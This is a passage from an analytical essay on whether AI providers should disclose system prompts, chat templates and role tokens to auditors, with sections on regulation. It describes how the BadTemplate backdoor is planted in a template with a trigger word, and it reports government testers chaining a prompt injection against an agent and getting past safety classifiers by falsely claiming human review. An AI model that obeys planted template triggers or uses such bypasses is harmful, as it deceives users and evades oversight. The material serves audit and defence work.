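Auditors can often get a model to repeat part of its system prompt, but they can't be sure that they have all of it. This is a problem in audits for discrimination, because an instruction they missed may affect only certain users.

*Position is Power* (2025), by Neumann and colleagues, identifies system prompts as a mechanism of bias in language models. A typical test for bias sends pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as a loan applicant's sex. If the answers differ consistently, the auditor has found unequal treatment without seeing the system prompt, but doesn't know whether the model learned the bias in training or is following an instruction. The cause matters for fixing the bias, because retraining a model costs far more than deleting a sentence from a prompt.

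The auditor also has to think of the right pairs to compare. Meta's leaked instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot included a rule for users who said they were deaf. Whether or not the rule was unfair, an auditor without the text would probably have missed its effect unless they had compared deaf and hearing users with the same support problem. An auditor with the full text could have designed a test for the rule.

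An auditor who tests the model through the programming interface can miss a rule in the chatbot's system prompt, because that prompt is normally absent there. A fair result from the interface therefore does not show that the chatbot treats users fairly.

### A backdoor in the template

Templates for open-weight models are usually small programs that run on every request. A template places role tokens and can also add sentences to the prompt, but the user normally sees only the answer.

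In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this to build a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. The attacker downloads an open-weight model, adds one instruction to the part of the template that writes the system message, and republishes the package. The instruction is to give a particular answer whenever a certain word or sentence appears. The attacker doesn't need to train the model or change its parameters.

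The researchers tested the attack on sorting tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The table shows the results, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 70B with a trigger word. The chance column shows how often inputs would get the attacker's chosen label if the model ignored the trigger and sorted them correctly.

| Task | Accuracy, clean template | Accuracy, altered template | Attack success | Chance |
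|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 94.3 | 94.5 | 99.6 | 50.0 |
| Spam (2 classes) | 95.5 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| News topics (4 classes) | 94.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
| Encyclopedia entries (14 classes) | 94.3 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 7.1 |
| Products (6 classes) | 87.8 | 87.3 | 35.6 | 16.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the backdoor. An auditor would find it only if the test happened to include the trigger. If the trigger appeared in one of every 100,000 ordinary requests, a test with 680 prompts would have about a 0.7% chance of containing it.

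The attack was less reliable on some smaller models. With Phi-3.5, for instance, the trigger word didn't raise the success rate on film reviews above chance. Wang, Li and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 through their interfaces, where they couldn't change the templates. They put the same instruction in the system prompt instead, and it worked at least 91% of the time on every task. These results show that the models would follow such an instruction, but not that an outsider could plant one in a closed service.

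A person who reads an altered template can find the extra instruction, but automatic checks mostly missed it. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, Hugging Face's scanners detected none of the altered templates. The researchers also had GPT-4o check 40 altered templates five times each. It flagged the template as malicious in 15 of the 200 checks and never flagged a clean one. A newer model might do better.

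Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's template. Only the provider's employees, or someone who has broken into its systems, could add a hidden rule to it. Far more people can upload files to Hugging Face, and *BadTemplate* contains no evidence that any provider has added such a rule. But xAI has blamed one of Grok's failures on an unauthorised change, so the risk is not purely theoretical. Users noticed that change because it affected many unrelated conversations, whereas a rule with a rare trigger could go unnoticed for much longer.

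### From the tested version to the public one

Auditors often test a model before its release. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published results for a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar case where the institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received early versions of a model.

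Early testing gives the company time to fix problems, but the public may get a different system from the one tested, because the company can train the model further or keep the parameters and rewrite the system prompt. Outsiders can repeat the tests after release, and large differences in the results would show that something had changed. Similar results would be weaker evidence that the system was the same, because two different setups can score the same on a limited set of questions.

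The system prompt alone can measurably change how safely a model behaves, as Anthropic found with the chatbot's safety instructions for Claude Opus 5. An auditor who tested the model only through the programming interface, without those instructions, would have underestimated the chatbot's safety, while one who tested only the chatbot would have overestimated the safety of applications built without the instructions.

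### Detecting a later change

Return to the chatbot that refused 90% of harmful requests in March. The auditor wants to know in June whether the rate has fallen to 85%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With a separate random sample of prompts each time, the number they need for each test is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

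The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The two products in brackets measure how much the results vary randomly at each refusal rate, and 0.05 is the size of the fall. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a small one takes a much larger sample.

Using the same prompts in both tests would usually reduce the number. But Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognise familiar test prompts and answer them with a better model than it gives its customers.

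If the June test shows a fall, the auditor still doesn't know why. The company may have retrained the model, deleted a safety instruction, relaxed a filter or changed which earlier messages the template keeps. If the auditor had the template and inserted text from both March and June, they could see whether the format had changed. They would still need to run the model with both versions to find out whether the change affected the result.

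Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes. The first changed the default amount of reasoning. The second was a bug that, according to InfoQ (2026), deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of only once after a period of inactivity. The third was an instruction added to the system prompt on 16 April, which limited final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25.

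InfoQ reports that Anthropic found no problem with the new instruction in weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests with and without parts of the prompt, and found that quality had dropped by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic says the instruction lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

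The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, even though its engineers could see the whole system. If Claude had completed 90% of tasks before a change, an outside auditor would have needed about 1,770 tasks for each version to detect a drop of three percentage points.

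Claude Code was also an unusually open case, because outsiders can intercept its system prompt and could have compared the new version with the old one. They could not do this with text that a provider adds on its own servers.

### Watching for changes continuously

Researchers can monitor a service instead of testing it twice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) recorded the probabilities of a single output token from 189 hosted services every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 services. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not give details about the changes when asked, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

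Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. The method works only where the interface reveals token probabilities, and Anthropic's did not in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. The count therefore does not show that closed models are more stable.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes in a model using only the text of its answers. Its method searches for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can then shift the odds from 50–50 to 80–20, which shows up after relatively few requests. The researchers used the method on 131 services and estimated that it cost one-thirtieth as much as the alternatives. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids the search by sending the same ordinary prompts to every service.

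This sensitivity can be a disadvantage when the provider inserts text. The model's probabilities depend on every token in its input, so a new sentence in a hidden prompt could trigger the same alarm as a new model. Even a new date might trigger it, so a monitor for a model such as GPT-5, whose hidden text contains the current date, might have to treat daily changes as normal. An auditor can use these methods to decide when to start investigating, but needs the provider to explain what changed.

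### Kimi K2 and gpt-oss

An auditor can find the cause when the format is public. Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, publishes a test of whether other companies host the model correctly. The test sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot used on its own service and compares the resulting tool calls (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*).

A developer who ran the test on vLLM, the open-source serving program, got 218 valid tool calls from about 4,000 requests, while Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the developer began looking for the faults by applying the public template themselves and sending the finished text to an interface that adds no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the model was working and the problem was in how vLLM used the template.

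The server had left out the markers that open the assistant's reply, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. In a second fault, vLLM converted empty text in earlier messages into a list, and the template copied the list's brackets and labels into the prompt. In the third, the software that reads the model's output rejected tool calls whose IDs differed slightly from the official pattern.

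After Moonshot corrected the template, the same test produced 1,007 valid tool calls. Another 318 were invalid, partly because the model called tools the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with an extra component that restricts which tools the model can name. It also rewrites the IDs in earlier messages before the model sees them. The developer could not have learned about either step from the template, and the article credits Moonshot's engineers with the explanation. A public format therefore doesn't show everything a service does to a request, but it narrows the search considerably.

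A host's numbers need careful interpretation. In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* for a later version of the model, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, about 13% fewer. Every call from both was valid. Moonshot's own faster service made 1,984, so some variation is normal even within one company.

Moonshot later expanded the test to cover images, long answers and coding. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that differences between its official service and other hosts were widespread, and that many early complaints turned out to involve incorrect sampling settings. It also gives hosts early access to new models so they can correct their software before customers use it.

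An auditor can check a service that hosts gpt-oss in a similar way, because OpenAI has published the harmony format. The format adds six tokens to a user's question, including those that open the reply. The auditor can add these to the tokens in the question and the expected system message, then compare the total with the host's count. They can also reproduce the date that vLLM inserts, since its code is public. An unexplained difference would give the auditor a specific question to ask the host. With OpenAI's closed models, the auditor would not know what total to expect.

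### Government testers with deeper access

Some auditors have access beyond the public interface. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both described their work with these bodies in September 2025.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker, but CAISI's testers combined them with a prompt injection to create an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack could take control of the systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

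The UK institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections during tests. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which included cases where harmful content could pass in or out without triggering moderation.

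Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access to its classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The testers received early versions, details of the system's design, the classifiers' scores and models with different levels of protection. They found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the content could get it past the classifiers. They also built a jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that one weakness.

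Neither company mentions the prompt format in its list of what it provided. The testers may have received it anyway, since both lists are summaries and Anthropic's includes extensive documentation. The UK AI Security Institute itself says only that it had in-depth access, including private tools and details of the safeguards.

By switching protections on and off, testers can learn some things that they could not learn from the format alone. If an attack fails with a filter on and succeeds with it off, the testers know that the filter stopped it. To separate the effect of training from that of the system prompt, they would also have to remove or change the prompt. The companies do not say whether the testers could do that.

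CAISI's testing has since expanded. In May 2026, the cybersecurity news site teiss covered tests of models from Google, xAI and Microsoft. Microsoft said it would work with government scientists on shared datasets and methods for assessing advanced models, but did not name the models.

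## Should providers disclose their formats, and to whom?

A provider can show different parts of its prompt format to different people. It could publish the system prompt, explain the template to developers and show the role tokens only to auditors. Companies already treat these parts differently. Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-4.5 with its role tokens and template, but the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of Z.ai's frontier systems in November 2025. Anthropic publishes its chatbot's system prompts, which don't reveal the tokens around them. A reason for publishing a system prompt may therefore not justify publishing role tokens.

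### The case for secrecy

Hiding the role tokens makes some attacks harder. An attacker who doesn't know them has to use another model's markers or search for an imitation that works, and the provider may notice a long search.

But the extra cost is modest. Phantom's full search used about 184 million tokens in one setting. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $184, and the attacker might reuse the result against many applications built on the same model. The risk of detection probably deters more attackers than the price. Secrecy helps most against people who can't run a search, and a provider can already weaken their attacks by encoding typed markers as ordinary text.

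Some people in the industry have made a similar argument about system prompts. ITPro's August 2024 article *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports warnings that criminals could study published prompts for weaknesses. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro agreed that knowing a prompt might help with some jailbreaks, but pointed out that many others don't depend on it and that prompt injections often begin by telling the model to forget its system prompt. An attacker can give that instruction without having read the prompt.

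Secrecy can also give a provider time to fix a mistake. Suppose a software update makes a provider's servers encode typed markers as real role tokens. If the tokens are secret, the provider may fix the error before many attackers can exploit it, whereas anyone could exploit it the same day if the tokens were public. This argument supports hiding role tokens more than hiding system prompts, because anyone who knows the tokens' exact characters can use the error to forge a message.

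Security researchers usually gain this time by reporting a flaw privately, giving the company a deadline to fix it and then publishing. That keeps the flaw secret for a while, and the design can stay public. Unlike this procedure, a secret format offers some protection even before anyone has noticed the flaw. But it also makes the flaw harder to notice, because a developer who doesn't know the markers can't test whether the server encodes them safely.

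The commercial argument for secrecy is stronger for system prompts than for role tokens, which contain much less to copy. A system prompt of several thousand words contains many decisions about how a product should behave, and its tool descriptions may reveal features that a competitor would like to copy. The harmony format needs only seven special tokens, and OpenAI has published them. A template could still reveal product plans, for example by including a channel for an unannounced feature.

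Publication can also have commercial value. Alastair Paterson, who runs the data protection company Harmonic Security, told ITPro that Anthropic seemed to be using its published prompts to set itself apart from OpenAI and Google. He thought Anthropic had probably judged that this benefit outweighed any added risk. He was talking about system prompts, though, and publishing a list of token IDs would probably bring a company less publicity.

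Finally, a provider may not want outsiders to depend on details that may change, and OpenAI warned that ChatML might. This is a good reason to refuse prompts that developers have formatted themselves, but a weaker reason to hide the format. A provider can describe its template, number each version and still accept only structured messages. Anthropic already does part of this by documenting the prompt it builds around a developer's tools.

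Hiding the inserted text doesn't stop developers from depending on it either. Those whose evaluations broke because of GPT-5's inserted date depended on that text without knowing what it contained. Publishing it would have let them plan for it.

### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that capable attackers will get the information anyway. Shaked Reiner, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, told ITPro that attackers would inevitably obtain system prompts, so publishing them mainly helps ordinary users who otherwise couldn't read them. The extraction studies largely support him.

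The argument is weaker for role tokens. Attackers usually obtain only an imitation of the tokens, and how well it works depends on the model. Public templates from other models worked well against Kimi K2 but almost never against GLM-4.5. A provider with an unusual format could therefore lose some protection by publishing it, especially if its server encodes typed markers badly.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains a widely used list of the main risks in applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers to assume that attackers know the system prompt's contents and not to use the prompt as a security control. Even without the exact wording, attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by sending messages and observing the answers.

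In one of OWASP's examples, the system prompt of a bank's chatbot sets a $5,000 daily transaction limit. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, an attacker can exceed it by persuading the chatbot to make an exception. If the bank's server checks every transaction, the attacker gains little from knowing the limit. OWASP therefore recommends that developers keep passwords and permissions out of the prompt and enforce important rules with software outside the model. For tasks that need different levels of access, it recommends using several agents, each with only the access it needs.

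OWASP's page doesn't mention role tokens, and its advice doesn't settle whether providers should publish them. A provider can't remove role tokens the way a developer can remove a password from a system prompt, because the model needs them to read a conversation. The nearest equivalent is to make a leak harmless by encoding user text correctly and limiting what the model can do if someone fools it.

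A second argument for disclosure is that secrecy hinders defenders more than it hinders attackers. An attacker can get by with an imitation of the format, but developers who build filters and auditors who have to explain a changed result need the real one.

A provider could reply that it can help defenders confidentially, without publishing anything. This works well for a small group of auditors, but not for all the developers who use a popular model. Suppose each recipient has a 0.01% chance of leaking the format in a given year. With 20 auditors, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.2%. With 10,000 developers, it is

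1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A provider that explains its template to developers should expect the template to become public. It could still withhold the text and IDs of the role tokens. Developers could explain many failures without those details if they knew which earlier messages the template keeps and where it inserts text.

Published formats also get more testing. Public templates helped a developer repair vLLM's handling of Kimi K2, and they let Zhan and colleagues find gaps in many models' lists of special tokens. Reiner argued more broadly that sharing information about private models would help the industry develop security standards.

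However, both examples involve open-weight models. Publishing the format of a closed model would let outsiders test real markers through the public interface, but not compute gradients or examine the model's internal states. It would also help attackers immediately, while the provider might need weeks of training to correct a weakness the attackers found. Publication is most useful when the provider has already tested the format and can respond quickly to reports of weaknesses.

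The last argument is that users have an interest in knowing what instructions the model they rely on has been given. For example, Meta instructed WhatsApp's support chatbot not to mention data protection authorities, which a user with a privacy complaint would want to know. The user would learn nothing useful from seeing the role tokens around that instruction.

Training also shapes a chatbot's answers, so publishing the system prompt doesn't fully explain them. Peter van der Putten, who works on AI at the software company Pegasystems and at Leiden University, told ITPro that publication was a significant step for AI ethics, but warned against overestimating the prompt's importance or the risk of publishing it. A published prompt can mislead users if the company runs a different one, as xAI did in July 2025.

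### Forms of disclosure

The table compares six ways to disclose a format. A provider could combine them, for example by publishing its system prompt and a change log while showing the role tokens only to auditors.

| Form | Audience | Content | Benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | Role tokens, template and inserted text | Outsiders can reconstruct a request | Attackers can exploit encoding errors at once |
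| Versioned change log | Everyone | The date and nature of each change | Auditors know when to repeat a test | The provider may leave out changes or describe them vaguely |
| Test cases without the template | Developers, hosting companies and auditors | Sample conversations and expected results | Outsiders can check a service without seeing its format | The provider may tune the service to the tests |
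| Cryptographic commitment | Everyone at first, an auditor later | A short code that fixes one version of the format | The provider can't rewrite the record later | The server may have used another version |
| Confidential access | Accredited auditors | The whole format, including past versions | Auditors can look for the cause of a result | The format may leak, and the public has to trust the auditors |
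| Delayed publication | Everyone | The format of an older model | Researchers can reinterpret earlier results | A newer model may use the same format |

A change log is useful even if it contains none of the text. The auditor who compared a chatbot's refusal rate in March and June would know from dated entries whether the system prompt had changed between the tests. The log has to cover every layer, because a log of system prompts alone would miss a change to the template, such as a new rule for dropping earlier messages.

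Moonshot's published test for companies that host Kimi K2 shows how test cases can work. A provider of a closed model could publish conversations with the number of input tokens each should produce, so that a change in the count would reveal a change in the format or the inserted text. A tool that tells developers whether their text contains a role token would help them build filters, but the provider would have to be more careful with it, because attackers could use it to test guesses until they found the real tokens.

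A cryptographic commitment lets a provider fix a record now and reveal it later. The provider computes

c = H(r, d)

Here d is a document containing the format, r is a long random number, and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a code of fixed length. Changing a single comma in d produces a different code, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code. The provider publishes c in March but keeps r and d. If it gives both to an auditor in June, the auditor can repeat the calculation. A result that matches c shows that d is the document the provider had in March.

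The random number r prevents attackers from using the code c to check their guesses. Phantom had more than 20,000 candidate templates. If d contained only a template and the provider left out r, an ordinary computer could calculate the code for every candidate in about a second and see whether any matched c. With r included, an attacker would have to guess r too.

A provider could make separate commitments for its system prompt and its role tokens, which would let it reveal the prompt without the tokens. It should also publish a new commitment only when the document changes. Otherwise, a new random number would produce a new code for the same document, and outsiders couldn't tell whether anything had changed.

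The commitment doesn't prove that the server used the committed format. An auditor who later receives d can work out how many tokens their March requests should have contained and compare the totals with the bill. A mismatch would need an explanation, but matching totals would be reassuring rather than conclusive, because two different prompts can have the same length. A signed statement from a trusted execution environment would be better evidence if it covered the template.

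Publishing formats after a delay could show how much protection secrecy gave the closed models that Chang and colleagues attacked. If a provider published an old model's format while the model was still available, researchers could repeat the attacks with the real markers and measure the difference. Waiting until the model was retired would be safer for customers, but researchers could then no longer run this test.

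The main difficulty with publishing an old format is that a new model may still use it. Publication would then expose the provider's current products, unless the provider had since changed the role tokens, which requires training. Old system prompts are easier to publish because a provider can change a prompt's wording at any time.

### The EU code of practice

In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that the companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments and none to share it with civil society. ITPro quoted the letter in its article on Anthropic's prompts. Since then, the European Union has introduced a voluntary code that gives a regulator access to system prompts.

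The European Commission (2025) published the code of practice as a way for providers of general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

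Companies that sign the chapter agree to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must include the system prompt and explain how the model should prioritise different kinds of instructions. Companies must submit it by the time the model goes on sale, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report.

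The code requires signatories to show their system prompts to a regulator, but not to users. They have to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

None of these provisions mentions role tokens or chat templates. The code defines a system prompt as the instructions, guidelines and context that a model receives before a user interaction begins. This definition would cover the date OpenAI inserts for GPT-5, and probably most tool instructions. It would not clearly cover a reminder that the provider adds during a conversation, although that can change the model's behaviour just as much.

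The AI Office may be able to obtain the template in another way. Signatories must provide, on request, a detailed description of how the model fits into their AI systems and how the software components feed into one another. A template is software that produces the model's input, so a request could reasonably include it. However, the AI Office would have to know to ask for it, and a company might offer a general description instead of the exact text. Under the code's opening provisions, the AI Office will treat whatever it receives as confidential, in line with the AI Act.

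The code also leaves it unclear which system prompt a company has to provide when it uses several. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) argues that a signatory has to provide the prompt for each of its own systems that use the model, including its website, mobile apps and programming interface. This matters because the prompts can differ. Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view when someone tried to force a partisan answer to a political question, but the prompt for its programming interface did not.

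Chan's reading is unofficial. He bases it on the requirement's purpose, which he takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. He doesn't think the code generally covers prompts written by outside developers, because a provider can't foresee them before it releases the model.

Anthropic doesn't publish system prompts for its programming interface, and Chan presumes in a footnote that this is because the interface adds none. But Anthropic's documentation describes a special system prompt that the interface builds whenever a developer supplies tools. If the AI Office made the same assumption as Chan, it might not ask for that prompt.

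The submitted prompt also has to match the one in use. Chan suggests that the AI Office ask companies whether their submitted prompts are up to date, compare those prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, and request records of how companies prevent unauthorised changes. He warns that extracted prompts may be unreliable. These checks would be useful but indirect, since none shows what a server sends to the model.

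Small changes could easily go unreported. Under the European Commission's code, a company must update its report when it has reason to believe its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The instruction that made Claude Code's work worse in April 2026 probably wouldn't have required an update, because it affected the quality of the work rather than a serious safety risk. Even if it had, Anthropic removed the instruction after four days, and companies have five business days to send an update after approving it.

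Evaluators get more detailed access under the code. Companies must give their evaluation teams the system prompt where it is relevant to the risk and the method of testing. Where appropriate, they must also provide gradients, the model's reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The list ends with "other technical details", which could include the template. A team would need the template to optimise an attack using gradients. Except in specified cases, companies must involve independent external evaluators as well as their own staff.

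The code also contains a limited version of the legal safe harbour that independent researchers need. Companies may not retaliate, legally or technically, against external evaluators for testing a released model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. None of these conditions specifically forbids reconstructing a hidden template.

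### Rules for US government buyers

The US government can ask for information as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy: they should be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order.

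Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, resources for users, and a way for users to report problems. System prompts belong to an optional second level of requests, for agencies that need more information for a particular purpose. These agencies can ask for the prompts that guide the model's answers, especially where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If the vendor did not develop the model, they can also ask about any system prompts and filters the vendor has added.

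Neither level of the guidance mentions role tokens or templates. The guidance also directs agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data. OMB gives model weights as its example, but a vendor could argue that a secret prompt format is sensitive too. An agency could still try to negotiate for the format in the contract.

The neutrality principle gives developers an unusual reason to publish their system prompts. It forbids them to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. On one reading, a developer could be allowed to include a partisan instruction in a prompt that users can read but not in a hidden one, regardless of the role tokens around it.

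Agencies can enforce the requirements through their contracts. Under the guidance, they are to make the relevant terms a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. By May 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) had issued a mandatory purchasing policy to carry out the guidance, and the policy also covers the agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

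Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for requiring little scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to change only where practicable. Relying on a system prompt supplied by the vendor has a similar weakness to vendor self-evaluation, because the agency cannot independently confirm that the model receives that prompt. The guidance also exempts national security systems and will expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

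### Independent audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (formerly SB 315) requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from January 2028. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. As of July 2026, it was the only US AI law with such a requirement, according to DLA Piper (2026), although a draft federal bill suggested that others might follow.

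The audit checks whether a company has published a suitable safety framework and follows it. The company must also publish a report on each new model, including its release date, its intended uses and a summary of risk assessments. The sections on frameworks, published reports and audits don't mention system prompts, templates or role tokens.

Auditors are nevertheless entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. Whether this includes the prompt format will probably depend on what the company's framework claims. If a company relies on a safety instruction in its system prompt to prevent dangerous answers, an auditor would have a good case for seeing that prompt. The auditor might also need the template to find out whether the instruction or the model's training prevents those answers.

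The company can require the auditor to work on its premises, keep the material confidential and make no notes or copies. These limits reduce the risk of a leak, but they could prevent the auditor from comparing this year's format with last year's. With a cryptographic commitment, the auditor could take away a short code that reveals nothing about the format, then use it the following year to check that the company had produced the same document.

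The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but can remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Illinois officials can request the report, but DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. They could therefore see less than the EU's AI Office, which normally receives a signatory's report in full.

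The audit report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The public could then learn whether the auditor had examined the system prompt, the template and the role tokens, even if these stayed secret, unless the company could justify removing that description too.
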